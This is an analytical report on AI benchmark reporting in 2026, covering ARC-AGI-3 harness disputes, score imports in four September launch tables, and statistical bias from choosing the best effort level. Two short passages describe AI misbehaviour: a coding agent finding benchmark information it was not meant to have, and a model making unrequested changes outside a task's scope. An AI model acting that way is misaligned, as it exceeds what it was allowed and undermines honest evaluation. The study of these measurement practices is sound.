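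When developers launch a model, they often copy rivals' published scores instead of running the rivals' models themselves. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) documents this for the launches of September 2026. Developers also usually don't report results from the old harness beside those from a new one to show how much the new harness added. Epoch AI came closer to doing this when it upgraded its SWE-bench harness in February 2026 and scores rose significantly. It gave the new setup a new version number, retested the most important models and left the older results out of its default chart.

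Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer would have kept its private harness if the harness had lowered its score, but Anthropic's minimal 2024 harness gives less reason for suspicion than most. Anthropic described it in enough detail for others to imitate, left most decisions to the model, and predicted that outside developers would soon get better scores from Claude than Anthropic had.

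## ARC-AGI-3: a developer disputes the official harness, 2026

Developers can choose their own harness for SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, but not for official scores on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the visual puzzles on which o3 was so expensive to run, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 and used the same minimal harness for every model's official score. Four months after the release, OpenAI argued that this harness made its model look much weaker than it was.

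ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 puzzle games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs, as the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets out. For each completed level it is

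level score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human baseline, roughly the median among the people who completed that level. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Beating the baseline earns only a small bonus. Later levels count for more, so the sixth has six times the weight of the first, and a model gets nothing for levels it doesn't finish. In a six-level game, a model that completes the first three levels at the human pace scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 21, or 29%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

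### Why ARC Prize used a minimal harness

The official harness gave each model a five-sentence prompt and no tools. It carried the model's written reply forward to the next turn, so a model could leave itself notes. ARC Prize wanted to measure how a model handles a game that nobody has prepared it for, so it wanted to exclude systems whose designers had studied the public games, and also systems designed for games of this type.

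ARC Prize had some evidence that such preparation distorts scores. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the others. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that gains from a specially engineered harness do not carry over to unfamiliar games. Two games are weak evidence for such a general claim, but they show how uneven the gains can be.

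ARC Prize accepted that a model might use tools behind its developer's API, where outsiders can't see them, and this gap in the rule later mattered. ARC Prize also predicted that the best general ideas from harness research would end up behind those APIs.

Scores were very low at first. Opus 4.6 led at release with 0.5%, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5. By early June, when Claude Opus 4.8 set a record of 1.5%, ARC Prize had reworded the official harness's prompt to explicitly invite models to carry context forward, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

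### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026. Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2% on 24 July. Five days later, OpenAI published its objection to the official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

Sol reasons privately before it writes a reply. The official harness kept the reply but discarded the private reasoning, so at every move Sol had to interpret the game again from a record of past moves and brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most 42 grids. In one public game, people need about 50 actions for level six. A model could therefore lose the record of how a level began before finishing it, and this was most likely on the long, late levels that count most.

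OpenAI reran Sol with two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. "Retained reasoning" keeps the model's private reasoning available on later turns, and "compaction" summarizes a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on these games.

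The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. But Sol's score came from the public games, while Opus 5's came from the semi-private set, 55 unpublished games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. Sol's official score of 7.8% is also from the semi-private set. If the two settings had raised that score in the same proportion as the public one, Sol would have reached about 22%, still behind Opus 5. That estimate is only a guess, but there was no better evidence for a win. ARC Prize had also tested Opus 5 only at high effort because the testing window was short (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

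Nobody can reliably convert a score on one set of games into a score on the other. The benchmark's paper describes the public games as materially easier, which fits Sol's official scores of 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the other. But ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder.

François Chollet, who designed the benchmark and co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted OpenAI's point. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general API settings if the developer offered them to every API customer and had not created them for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but could accept that if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

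The official comparison may not have been equal. According to The Decoder, the dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older type of API that lacked features Anthropic's API already had. If so, the same harness could have preserved more of Claude's work than of Sol's, even with an identical prompt.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, ARC Prize tested it in two harnesses and published both sets of results. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward its visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's features for managing memory, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs (to the nearest $100) for the semi-private games.

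| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

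The headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best for each harness and come from different effort levels. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is 35.9 points. Each score comes from a single run. With 55 games, the standard error of the 62.7% score could be as large as 6.5 points, but chance can't explain a gap this large. The differences among the adapter scores are too small to mean much.

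Reasoning effort made little difference when Astra could keep its reasoning, but it made a large difference in the Standard harness. Oddly, Astra did better there with no reasoning than with low effort. This may be because a model with no private reasoning has to work things out in its visible reply, which the Standard harness preserves. ARC Prize did not test this explanation, and with one run per setting, the gap between no reasoning and low effort could be partly luck.

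When Astra solved a game in both harnesses at the same effort level, it also used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. This supports OpenAI's diagnosis that Sol had been wasting effort working out the same game again and again. It also means the higher score did not come from using more tokens, unlike the gains from voting over many answers.

Spending limits raise a separate parity problem. ARC Prize's policy caps the cost of a semi-private run at $10,000, and a note on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* limits the display to systems below that amount. All twelve Astra runs cost more than $10,000. If a tester enforces a budget for one model and waives it for another, the second model gets more chances to finish, whichever harness it uses.

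### What OpenAI put in its launch table

OpenAI's launch table lists 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. The entries for Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are blank. All three scores come from the same semi-private games, but Astra's comes from the Provider Adapter and the other two from the Standard harness. A footnote says Astra ran with two changed settings "to better match real-world performance". It doesn't mention that the other models ran without those settings, or that Astra scored 62.7% without them.

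OpenAI could not have rerun Opus 5 itself, because ARC Prize does not give developers the semi-private games. But it could have used Astra's Standard score, which ARC Prize published on launch day, and Astra would still have come first. At high effort, the only level at which ARC Prize had tested Opus 5, Astra led by 24.6 points in the Standard harness. Its lead in OpenAI's table is almost 70 points.

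The comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% spread widely. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that these scores come from different tests and admits that her own publication, The Next Web, had put them side by side. Her headline overstates the harness's role. Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games with the same two settings, and Astra scored eight times as high as Sol in the Standard harness. Astra therefore had most of its lead over Sol before OpenAI changed the settings. Willison reported both of Astra's scores and their costs, and noted that Fable 5 had no published result.

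OpenAI had been more open in July, when it gave Sol's score on the public games under both the old and new settings. In September it left the old setting out of its table, so readers had to go to ARC Prize to find out how much of Astra's score depended on the change.

It is harder to judge whether OpenAI would have kept the new settings if they had lowered its score. It recommended them publicly five weeks before Astra's launch and already used them in its products, so it did not pick them after seeing Astra's results. But OpenAI looked into the harness because Sol's score was surprisingly low, and it says it found the same fault in another benchmark after another low score. A developer that investigates only disappointing results will miss the errors that raise its scores, even if every correction it makes is valid.

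### Claude Opus 5 in other harnesses

Anthropic's model also scored far higher outside the Standard harness. On 21 August, NVIDIA reported that Opus 5 had completed all 183 levels of the public games in NVIDIA's agent system AVO, for a score of 100%. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* later reported that score for Strands Agents, an open-source kit for building AI agents. NVIDIA described its result as a rise from a 30% baseline, and the Strands Agents report compared its score with the official 30.16%. Both of those lower scores were measured on different games as well as in a different harness.

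| Model and harness | Semi-private games | Public games | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard | 7.8% | 13.3% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, two settings | – | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, Standard | 62.7% | – | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter | 99.9% | – | ARC Prize |
| Claude Opus 5, Standard | 30.2% | – | ARC Prize |
| Claude Opus 5, AVO | – | 100% | NVIDIA |
| Claude Opus 5, Strands | – | 99.95% | Strands Agents |

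A better-matched experiment suggests that most of the rise is real. *Schema* (2026) tests Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with Sol at two effort levels, on the same public games in two harnesses. Scores ranged from 1.2% to 20.2% in the official harness and from 86.1% to 99.2% in the Schema harness. The Schema harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan.

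In their July announcement, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain that they reran every game that scored below 80, using a second model or higher effort, and kept the better result. Selecting results this way can raise the headline score.

Schema would not qualify for an official score under Chollet's distinction, because its designers made it for these games. Strands Agents describes its harness as the one developers use in production every day, but the code it published for the run is more specialized. That code saves the current game board to a file, keeps a log of moves, and prompts the model to write its next moves in ARC-AGI-3's own action format. It builds on *PRO-LONG* (2026), a method that lets a model search its full history with code and whose developers evaluated it on ARC-AGI-3. The basic idea would be useful elsewhere,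 but this version contains knowledge of the benchmark's format.

AVO has a better claim to being general. According to FullStack, NVIDIA first built it to speed up low-level programs for graphics chips. In the ARC-AGI-3 run, AVO gave Opus 5 the board as text and a list of available actions, without explaining what the actions did (news.baeke.info, 2026). But NVIDIA used public games, and ARC Prize doesn't count results on those because a system's designers may have studied them.

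A harness can help a great deal without being tailored to any particular game. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes a harness that uses the same prompts for every game and includes no game-specific hints. GPT-5.5 scored 58.12% on the public games with this harness, although it had scored below 1% on the semi-private set with the official one. Rodionov also had to close leaks in earlier versions, because a coding agent with broad access to a computer may find information it isn't supposed to have.

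These systems also let the model run code, which the human testers could not do. ARC Prize tested Astra in PRO-LONG too, and the model wrote a maze solver and then a program to predict how patrolling guards would move. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The Provider Adapter is closer to the human test because it helps a model remember but does not give it a programming language.

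### Parity and the December results

OpenAI was right that the official harness understated Sol. A person playing one of these games remembers why they made the last move, and in OpenAI's own products Sol's earlier reasoning likewise stays available to it. The two settings contain nothing about ARC-AGI-3. The Standard harness also favoured models that put useful notes in their visible replies over models trained to rely on private reasoning.

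However, the adapter makes it harder to compare models. Each company designs its own memory features, so a difference in scores may come from better summaries instead of a better model. This matters to researchers comparing models, though customers may not care because they get the model and its memory features together. The retained reasoning is also hidden from outsiders, while anyone can read the notes a model keeps in the Standard harness. ARC Prize still believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with those notes alone.

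The sensible answer is to run every model both ways, and ARC Prize had done this for the leading models by December. The scores below are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, except for Fable 5.2's adapter score, which is from ARC Prize's *Results*. *Results* doesn't name the harness, but the score is too high to be the Standard score.

| Model | Provider Adapter | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
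| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

With adapters, the three models score nearly the same and have almost no room left to improve. In the Standard harness, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points and Gemini 4 Argon by 31. On 55 games, the 11-point gap could be chance, but the 31-point gap could not. The Standard harness therefore still separates models that look the same with adapters, though the differences may mostly reflect how well the models keep notes rather than how well they understand the games.

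The December ARC-AGI-3 competition also weakens the original case against specially built systems. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, using a system that ran offline on a third set of 55 games, which ARC Prize guards more closely than the semi-private ones. Preparation for this type of game can evidently carry over to games the designers have never seen, although such a score measures the designers' ingenuity as well as the system's.

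ARC Prize had promised in September to label the harness for each score. But its summary of results has a single ARC-AGI-3 column, which lists GPT-5.6's 7.78% and Opus 5's 30.16% from the Standard harness alongside GPT-6's 99.95% from the adapter. OpenAI's launch table mixed scores in the same way but included a footnote.

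## Four launches in one week, September 2026

In the first five days of September 2026, four developers released models and published tables comparing them with rivals. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. The next day, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash, a fast and cheap model, and Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, trained for long tasks with tools. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra last. Marie points out that someone who read only the published scores might pick Muse Spark 1.3 as the best coding agent, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, with Fable 5.1 far behind.

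The four tables share many benchmark names and some identical scores. But each table mixes the developer's own test results with scores from other sources.

### Where the rivals' scores came from

Anthropic describes its sources in Fable 5.1's system card, and OpenAI describes some of its sources in footnotes. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), refers readers to a separate methodology page, which Marie summarizes. Marie also covers Meta's methodology, as does Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026).

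| Developer | Rival scores it produced | Rival scores it imported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro on several biology and chemistry tests | Most others, from developers' system cards and public leaderboards |
| Google | None identified | Developers' own scores by default; DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0 from their leaderboards; Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 from Anthropic |
| Meta | Some, but Marie and Tenten don't list them | DeepSWE from its leaderboard; others from leaderboards or developers |
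| OpenAI | Claude models on HealthBench Professional and on OpenAI's internal tests | Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 from its leaderboard; BenchCAD from Anthropic; other rows without a stated source |

Google has used its default rule before. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* says that it uses the scores rival developers reported, and that Google tested a rival's model through the rival's paid interface only when it could find no published score. Meta used the highest comparable score for each rival, according to Tenten, and warned that its settings for other companies' models might not be the best ones.

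Marie traced some of OpenAI's unlabelled scores by matching them with earlier tables. In one row, OpenAI had repeated four of Anthropic's numbers and added one of Google's.

### Four scores on DeepSWE

DeepSWE v1.1 has 113 long programming tasks from 91 software projects. A model solves a task only if its code passes tests that check that the new feature works and that nothing else broke. The company Datacurve runs the public leaderboard.

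| Model | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | – | – | 67.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 73.7% | – | 73.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | – | – | 75.4% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | 74.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 74.0% | 74.0% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 72.7% | 73.0% | 72.7% |

The Google column comes from Zeeb's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained* (2026), and the Meta column comes from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*. Meta's 74.0% and 73.0% are probably rounded to whole numbers. Tenten reports that the leaderboard showed 74% and 73%, so Meta seems to have added a decimal place to its source's figures.

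The top three new models are Muse Spark 1.3, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and only 1.7 points, or about two tasks, separate them. With one trial per task, a score near 74% has a standard error of

SE = √(0.74 × 0.26 / 113) = 4.1 points

and two such scores would have to differ by more than 11 points to be statistically significant, unless the tester compared them task by task.

The developers probably ran more than one trial, because a single run on all 113 tasks can produce 73.5%, 74.3% or 75.2%, but none of the three published scores. Otherwise, they must have left some tasks out. Anthropic says it averaged five trials. But even with unlimited runs, the standard error in Miller's example with evenly spread difficulty would be 2.4 points, and two scores would have to differ by 6.6 points to be told apart. The published scores therefore can't rank the top three.

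Fable 5.1 trails them by 6.3 to 8.0 points, which may be a real difference. Anthropic partly blames the hidden tests, which the benchmark's makers often wrote around a single reference solution. In some failed runs it read, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 had failed the tests because it did more than an ambiguous task required, such as checking inputs and raising errors. That is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't say how often it happened, and the other models faced the same tests.

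Meta's comparison was better controlled than most. The leaderboard runs every model in mini-swe-agent, and Meta used the same harness for Muse Spark 1.3. But it tested the model at "max" effort, which customers could not yet use. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), Meta planned to release that version after more safety testing. Anthropic and OpenAI don't name the harness they used for their DeepSWE scores.

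Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* claims that Gemini 3.8 Flash beats "most larger frontier models" on DeepSWE at a fraction of the cost. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is one point, which is noise. The claim about cost is much better supported. Zeeb lists Gemini 3.8 Flash at $3.75 per million output tokens, compared with $20 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $25 for Opus 5. Gemini 3.8 Flash uses more tokens per task than its predecessor (roughly 30% more, according to one analysis Zeeb cites), but this offsets only a small part of the price difference.

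### Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 and AutomationBench

Claude Opus 5 was on sale before that week, and all four developers included it in their tables. They reported three different scores for it on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of 108 long tasks in which a model operates a Linux desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The benchmark's partial score gives credit for each checkpoint the model reaches. Opus 5 scores 75.4% in Anthropic's and Google's tables, 70.2% in OpenAI's and 68.3% in Meta's.

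Anthropic's score is the highest at least partly because it changed the test. It used the benchmark authors' August 2026 tasks with their later corrections, and added its own fixes to the task setup and grading scripts, which it had reported to the authors. It reran Opus 5 and Fable 5 under the same conditions as Fable 5.1, so its comparison of the three Claude models is sound. Anthropic says the new scores replace those in Opus 5's system card and can't be compared directly with results on earlier versions of the benchmark.

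Google nevertheless copied the 75.4% and put it beside 59.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If Google ran its own model without Anthropic's fixes, the comparison exaggerated Gemini's deficit. OpenAI instead used a subset of tasks that work offline, and took Opus 5's score from the official leaderboard, where the benchmark's creators had reproduced it. OpenAI states in a footnote that it did not use Anthropic's modified tasks and grading.

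OpenAI's choice was careful, and it also put GPT-6 Astra first. Astra's 72.6% is above the 70.2% for Opus 5, but below the 75.4% that Anthropic reported for Opus 5 and the 77.9% for Fable 5.1. OpenAI left Fable 5.1's cell blank, which was better than copying 77.9% from a modified test. But readers can't tell from these tables whether Astra or Fable 5.1 is better at using a computer.

The source of Meta's 68.3% is unclear; it could be Meta's own run, a leaderboard or Anthropic's older system card. Meta's policy of using the highest comparable score would not have required it to use 75.4%, because Anthropic had changed the tasks.

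The discrepancy on AutomationBench is larger. This benchmark from the software company Zapier tests whether a model can complete a job across business apps in a simulated company while following the company's policies. Anthropic lists Opus 5 at 26.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 19.6%, while Meta lists them at 50.3% and 46.7%.

Anthropic took the Claude scores from Zapier's leaderboard, which uses private tasks and gives credit only if the model meets every condition. Meta doesn't explain its scores on the page with its table, but it may have used public tasks or a scoring rule that gives partial credit. Both rivals score 23 to 27 points higher in Meta's table, which suggests that the whole test was different. There is no sign that Meta put its rivals at a disadvantage, since Opus 5 still narrowly beats Muse Spark 1.3, at 49.6%.

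A reader who compared scores across the two tables could easily get the order wrong. Meta reports 49.6% for Muse Spark 1.3 and OpenAI reports 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra, but the scores come from different tests. Opus 5 appears in both tables, which allows a rough comparison. Astra is 14.5 points ahead of Opus 5 in OpenAI's table, while Muse Spark 1.3 is 0.7 points behind it in Meta's, which suggests that Astra is the stronger model on this kind of work.

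Anthropic gave Fable 5 a zero on any AutomationBench task where its safeguards intervened, and did the same for both Fable models on OSWorld 2.0. These zeros may partly explain why Fable 5 scored only about 17% on AutomationBench, well below Opus 5.

### When a developer tests its rivals

A developer that reruns a rival's model avoids differences between two published tests, but it also controls how well the rival's model is tested. OpenAI reran three Claude models on HealthBench Professional, which uses 525 conversations written by physicians. The scores below include a penalty for long answers.

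| Model | Anthropic's run | OpenAI's run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 63.3% | 60.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% | 56.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 63.4% |

GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5 by 2.5 points using OpenAI's scores, but would have been level with it using Anthropic's. One known difference is that Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader, while OpenAI used GPT-5.4, which it says is part of the benchmark's intended procedure. OpenAI's comparison is better in one respect, because the same grader marked every model in the row. But a grader might give higher scores to answers in the style of its own developer's models, and neither company reports checking for this.

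Anthropic's reruns also differ from figures published elsewhere. On the harder half of BioMysteryBench, a test of biological data analysis, Anthropic measured Opus 5 at 51.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 28.8%. Google's table lists them at 49.4% and 44.7%, which narrows Opus 5's lead from 23 points to less than 5. Anthropic says it gave rival models at least as much network access as Claude, so restricted access is unlikely to explain the difference. Anthropic may have run GPT-5.6 Sol less effectively than another tester did, or the two companies may have used different versions of the test.

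### The best score at any effort

OpenAI says beneath its tables that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning that it tested a model at several effort levels and published the highest result. The rule is simple and lets each model use the setting that suits it. Taking the maximum also raises scores even when effort makes no difference.

Suppose GPT-6 Astra's true score is 74% at all six of its effort levels. Measured scores vary by chance, so the highest of the six will almost always be above 74%. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the highest score exceeds the true score by 1.27σ on average. For single trials on DeepSWE, where σ is 4.1 points, the average excess is 5.2 points.

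That figure is too high, because the model attempts the same 113 tasks at every effort level. The score at effort level j can be written as

score(j) = true score + T + R(j)

where T is luck in which tasks the benchmark happens to contain, and R(j) is luck in that particular run. If the tasks happen to suit the model, they raise all six scores by roughly the same amount, so picking the highest gains nothing from T. Only R(j) adds to the bias. In Miller's example, R(j) accounts for two thirds of the variance of a single trial, which reduces the bias to 4.3 points. Averaging five trials at each level reduces it further, to 1.9 points. That is still more than the gap between the first and third of the new models on DeepSWE.

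The bias can be smaller on other tests. Anthropic found that on two thirds of the 70 scientific computing tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, a given model succeeded either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. Results on such tasks vary little from run to run. The bias also shrinks when one effort level is clearly better than the rest, since luck then rarely decides which one scores highest. OpenAI doesn't say which effort level produced each score or how many trials it ran, so readers can't correct for the bias.

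This bias matters more because the models in the table don't all share it. Anthropic normally fixes the effort level in advance, so most of the Claude scores that OpenAI copied don't have the bias. Under the "maximum at any effort" rule, OpenAI would not have kept a setting that lowered the score.

Still, maximum effort doesn't always give the best result. On FrontierCode, a set of 150 coding tasks from the AI company Cognition, a model fails a task if it changes files outside the task's scope, even if the change is helpful. Fable 5.1 scored highest at medium effort because it made more small, unrequested changes at higher effort. Anthropic reported that score alongside Fable 5's score at extra-high effort, so it too used each model's best level on this benchmark. A developer can avoid the bias from picking the best level by choosing the level on one set of tasks and reporting the score on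 another. Publishing the score at every level, as ARC Prize did for GPT-6 Astra, at least lets readers see the choice.

### Extra instructions on FrontierCode

OpenAI also gave GPT-6 Astra extra instructions on FrontierCode to avoid unnecessary test files and unrelated cleanup, and to follow the project's existing conventions. The benchmark deducts marks for similar faults. OpenAI printed the full instructions in a footnote, said they resembled part of the instructions in its Codex product, and said it had not optimized the wording for the test.

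Anthropic had found that a similar instruction, asking Fable 5.1 to be brief, reduced changes outside the task's scope, but it published the scores from the unmodified test. OpenAI's table therefore compares Astra, which was given the extra instructions, with Claude models that were not.

| FrontierCode 1.1 | Extended | Main |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra instructions | 64.5% | 53.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 64.9% | 53.5% |
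| Claude Opus 5 | 63.6% | 53.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63.6% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.6% | 47.5% |

The instructions did not put Astra in first place, and the gaps among the top three models are too small to matter on 150 tasks. The bigger problem is that OpenAI didn't report Astra's score without the instructions. Its footnote also doesn't mention giving them to GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers can't tell how much of Astra's improvement over Sol came from the new model.

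OpenAI's defence is partly reasonable, because Codex customers get similar instructions. But OpenAI's footnotes mention no such instructions for any other benchmark, and this one penalizes exactly what the instructions discourage. Anthropic's decision is better evidence of restraint, since Anthropic knew of a change that reduced the fault and did not use it.

### Scores that changed after launch

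OpenAI appears to have changed the scores it reported for at least two rival models within days. Marie quotes OpenAI's Terminal-Bench 4.0 row with Fable 5 at 42.0% and Opus 5 at 52.3%, the same scores as in Anthropic's system card. OpenAI's page later listed 44.5% and 52.6%, with no footnote on the row. According to Anthropic, 44.5% is Fable 5's score on the benchmark's public leaderboard. Anthropic and Google both quote the leaderboard score for Opus 5 as 51.8%, not 52.6%, though the leaderboard may have changed too.

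Both changes favoured Anthropic but left the ranking the same, with GPT-6 Astra at 57.9% and Fable 5.1 at 55.8%. That lead is too small to be meaningful, since Anthropic puts the standard error of its own scores at 1.6 to 2 points. Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%. OpenAI left out that score, although it used Mythos scores in the Fable columns for two other benchmarks and explained this in a footnote. Using Fable 5.1 here is fair to customers, because most of them can't buy Mythos 5.1, but it understates what Anthropic's model can do.

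Correcting a copied score is good practice, but without a dated note, people who saved the table on different days have different numbers for the same model. Tenten was more open about its own error. Its first article described Meta's test of Muse Spark 1.3 as an independent leaderboard result, and Tenten acknowledges this at the start of the rewritten version.

### Is it wrong to import scores?

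Importing scores was common long before these launches. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In 22, the developers copied some or all of the scores for the models they compared with their own. In 8, they reran every comparison model under one setup. Only 8 of the 40 reports included any third-party evaluation.

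The reports date from 2020 to 2026, so the audit can't show whether the practice became more common as competition grew. Türkoğlu drew them at random from 64 eligible reports but left out models without a linked paper, which are probably less well documented. Two language models read the reports, a third settled their disagreements, and a script checked that their quotations were real. No person checked the results, although the first two models agreed well on these three questions. The audit doesn't cover closed models like the four released in September.

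Developers have good reasons to import scores. Marie argues that a published result can be better than a rerun if the source is clear and the test is the same, because a developer may not know how to get the best from a competitor's model. A competitor's test can produce scores far from other published results, as with the Claude scores on HealthBench Professional and the GPT-5.6 Sol score on BioMysteryBench. Developers also can't rerun some tests, including AutomationBench's private tasks and ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games. On simple tests such as GPQA, developers' own scores mostly matched Epoch AI's.

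Marie objects that the new model gets a fresh test with the newest harness and carefully chosen settings, while its rivals may be represented by older, rounded or lower-effort results. The September tables include examples of this. The DeepSWE scores Meta gave for its rivals were apparently rounded. On Chartography, a test of reading specialized charts, Anthropic ran its own models at maximum effort but showed Gemini 3.7 Flash at medium effort, because the published score used that setting.

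The objection is strongest for agent benchmarks, where the tasks, grading and harness all vary. None of the four developers measured every rival the same way as its own model. Meta came closest on DeepSWE by using the leaderboard's harness. OpenAI came closest on HealthBench Professional by rerunning the Claude models, but this left a competitor in charge of the test.

Developers sometimes import scores that show a competitor's model ahead of their own. Google copied a score for Opus 5 that was 16 points higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash's. OpenAI included an index from the independent company Artificial Analysis on which three Claude models beat GPT-6 Astra, with Fable 5.1 at 65.7 and Astra at 61.2.

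Türkoğlu recommends that developers rerun comparison models under one setup and say which scores they copied. Rerunning everything is expensive and sometimes impossible, but labelling a copied score takes little effort. According to Marie, Google's methodology page identifies copied scores by giving a default source and a list of exceptions. OpenAI names a source for only a few rows, so Marie had to match its numbers against other companies' tables.

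## Independent testers and their own harnesses

The mismatches in the September launch tables would disappear if one outside organization ran every model itself. Each model would get the same tasks, prompts and grader, and no developer would pick settings for its own product. The tester would still have to pick those settings and decide how long a model may work, which harness to use and how to mark a refusal, and even choices that apply to every model can suit some better than others.

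### Shared evaluation software

Many testers use free software libraries that contain the prompts and marking rules for a range of benchmarks. The research group EleutherAI maintains one called the Evaluation Harness, Stanford University runs HELM, and the UK government's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect.

In 2023, Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three implementations of MMLU (EleutherAI's, HELM's and the original code) and got different scores for the same model. An implementation can compare the probabilities a model gives to the letters A to D, compare the probabilities of the full answers, or have the model write a reply and mark it. Users also found a fault in how EleutherAI's code encoded the text, which put Meta's LLaMA models at a disadvantage even though Hugging Face's leaderboard ran every model through that code.

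Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) uses simple standard prompts, breaks the scores down by subject and releases every raw prompt and prediction. It cites Google's comparison of Gemini Ultra with GPT-4 as an example of why developers' MMLU scores were hard to compare.

Epoch AI runs its own tests in Inspect and lets readers open the logs of most runs after a check that blocks bots collecting training data. It uses each model's default level of randomness and usually runs GPQA Diamond 16 times. It measured Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 55% on that benchmark, give or take 3 points, while Anthropic had reported 65%. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings but can't say which ones, because developers often don't publish their prompts. Its marking is also strict about format. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond, well below the 25% expected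 from guessing, because it often failed to write its answer in the required form.

### How Artificial Analysis builds its index

Artificial Analysis began in 2023 as a side project of Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron. In Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), an interview with the two founders, Hill-Smith says they had to run the tests themselves because every developer prompted its models differently. His example is Gemini Ultra's MMLU score. He recalls Google putting 32 worked examples in the prompt, but Google had the model answer each question 32 times.

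The company combines several benchmarks into one number, the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the nine tests in version 5.0.

| Test | Subject | Weight | Tasks | Runs per task | Tools | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% | 91 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
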